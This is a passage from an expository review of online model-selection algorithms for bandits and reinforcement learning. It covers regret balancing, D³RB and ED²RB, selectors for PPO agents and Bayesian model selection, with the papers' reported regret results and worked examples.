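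Later methods need less knowledge. Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, let every candidate have its own regret limit, which may be wrong, and drop any candidate that violates it. (*Best of Both Worlds Model Selection* (2022) extends regret balancing to rewards that an adversary chooses.)

*Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2023) presents D³RB, a method that learns the limits on agents' regret during the run. D³RB assumes that agent i's regret after n_i rounds is d_i√n_i. It starts every d_i at a small value d_min and picks the agent with the lowest d_i√n_i. If an agent's rewards are too low to fit its assumed regret, D³RB doubles d_i instead of dropping the agent.

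Suppose one agent has averaged a reward of 0.5 over 100 rounds and another has averaged 0.85. With d = 1, the first agent's limit allows a shortfall of 1/√100 = 0.1 per round, which is less than the gap of 0.35. Ignoring margins of error, two doublings raise d to 4 and the allowed shortfall to 0.4. The first agent's estimated regret is now 4 × √100 = 40. If the second agent's d is 1, its estimated regret reaches 40 after 1,600 rounds, and the first agent waits until then. A variant called ED²RB estimates d directly from the reward gap instead of doubling it.

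For d_min = 1, the regret of D³RB is of order d*K√T + d*²√(KT), where d* is the coefficient of the best candidate. The second term contains d*² rather than d* because d* is not known in advance. A good guess for d_min reduces this extra regret, since the bound depends on d*²/d_min + d_min. If d* is 5, this sum is 10 for d_min = 5 but 26 for d_min = 1 or 25, so guessing five times too high is as harmful as guessing five times too low.

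Pacchiano and colleagues tested the methods on small simulated problems in which the candidates were themselves bandit algorithms. The other selectors included UCB, EXP3, which picks candidates at random but favours those with high estimated rewards, and Corral, which is designed for candidates that learn. These are the average total regrets over 100 runs:

| Difference between candidates | D³RB | ED²RB | UCB | EXP3 | Corral |
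|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (copies of one algorithm) | 431 | 560 | 574 | 5,892 | 5,498 |
| Amount of exploration, five arms | 1,608 | 1,413 | 918 | 3,007 | 2,807 |
| Amount of exploration, linear rewards | 1,150 | 1,135 | 3,052 | 2,491 | 2,605 |
| Number of features, linear rewards | 1,733 | 1,556 | 3,932 | 3,315 | 3,166 |

Choosing among identical copies of an unreliable algorithm is useful because some runs go well and others get stuck. If each copy fails 30% of the time, four independent copies will all fail less than 1% of the time.

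### Six selectors for PPO

*Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025) compared six selectors: D³RB, ED²RB, Corral, UCB, EXP3 and Classic Balancing, the 2020 method with fixed limits and elimination. The selectors chose among five agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm for training neural-network agents. The agents had different step sizes, from 0.01 down to 0.000001. The step size controls how much each update changes the network. The tests used three environments from the physics simulator MuJoCo, with three runs of each experiment.

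D³RB and ED²RB earned the highest rewards. UCB was ahead early in training but then levelled off. It kept using a step size that had worked well at first, even after other step sizes became better. Afshar and Pacchiano say standard bandit rules fall short here because an agent's expected reward changes as it trains, and a different agent can become the best. They attribute the poor results of Classic Balancing to its fixed theoretical limits, which don't adapt to the rewards that agents actually earn.

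The first explanation is incomplete, because D³RB also evaluates agents by the average of all their rewards. Its advantage probably comes from exploring more in long runs. If an agent loses a fixed amount per round, the number of rounds it receives grows like √T under regret balancing and like log T under UCB1. With only three runs per experiment, small differences between the selectors are weak evidence that one is better.

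This exploration takes a large share of the training. In another experiment, D³RB chose among three network designs for agents playing Atari games. It performed about as well as the best design trained alone, but gave that design only 41–58% of the rounds. The weakest design, which failed in almost every game, still got 19–28%. In Afshar and Pacchiano's formula, each agent's share is proportional to 1/d_i², so an agent with twice the regret coefficient d_i gets a quarter as many rounds. The formula is only a rough guide, although they state it as exact, because the proof drops constant factors as large as 9.

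### The Bayesian variant

*Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) replaces the regret limits with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments the selector might face. Its method, B-MS, updates this distribution with every action and reward, whichever candidate produced them. In each round, B-MS draws an environment from the updated distribution and calculates the total regret each candidate's past actions would have had there. It then selects the candidate with the lowest total for that round.

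For K candidates, the regret of B-MS is of order d*K√T + √(KT), averaged over environments drawn from the prior. Ignoring constants, this is about 2,700 for d* = 5, K = 5 and T = 10,000, compared with 8,100 for D³RB. The comparison isn't quite fair to D³RB, whose guarantee holds in each environment separately and needs no prior.

In tests with UCB algorithms that explored by different amounts, B-MS did almost as well as the best of six candidates over 1,000 rounds, and it came close to the best of five in a larger problem with linear rewards. B-MS can also benefit from a candidate designed to use special information. In one environment, three poor arms encoded in binary which of eight other arms was best. B-MS, which could also use a candidate that decoded this information, had lower regret than Thompson sampling, a standard Bayesian bandit method.

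The guarantee requires the prior to be correct. Afshar and colleagues tested B-MS with a prior that favoured the wrong one of two arms. B-MS recovered when one of its four candidates had the correct prior, but did poorly when none did. Letting all the candidates learn from each other's data improved the results in every case. All these tests used simple bandit problems, where updating the distribution is easy. For an agent like PPO in a physics simulator, the user would need a prior over whole environments and a practical way to update it.
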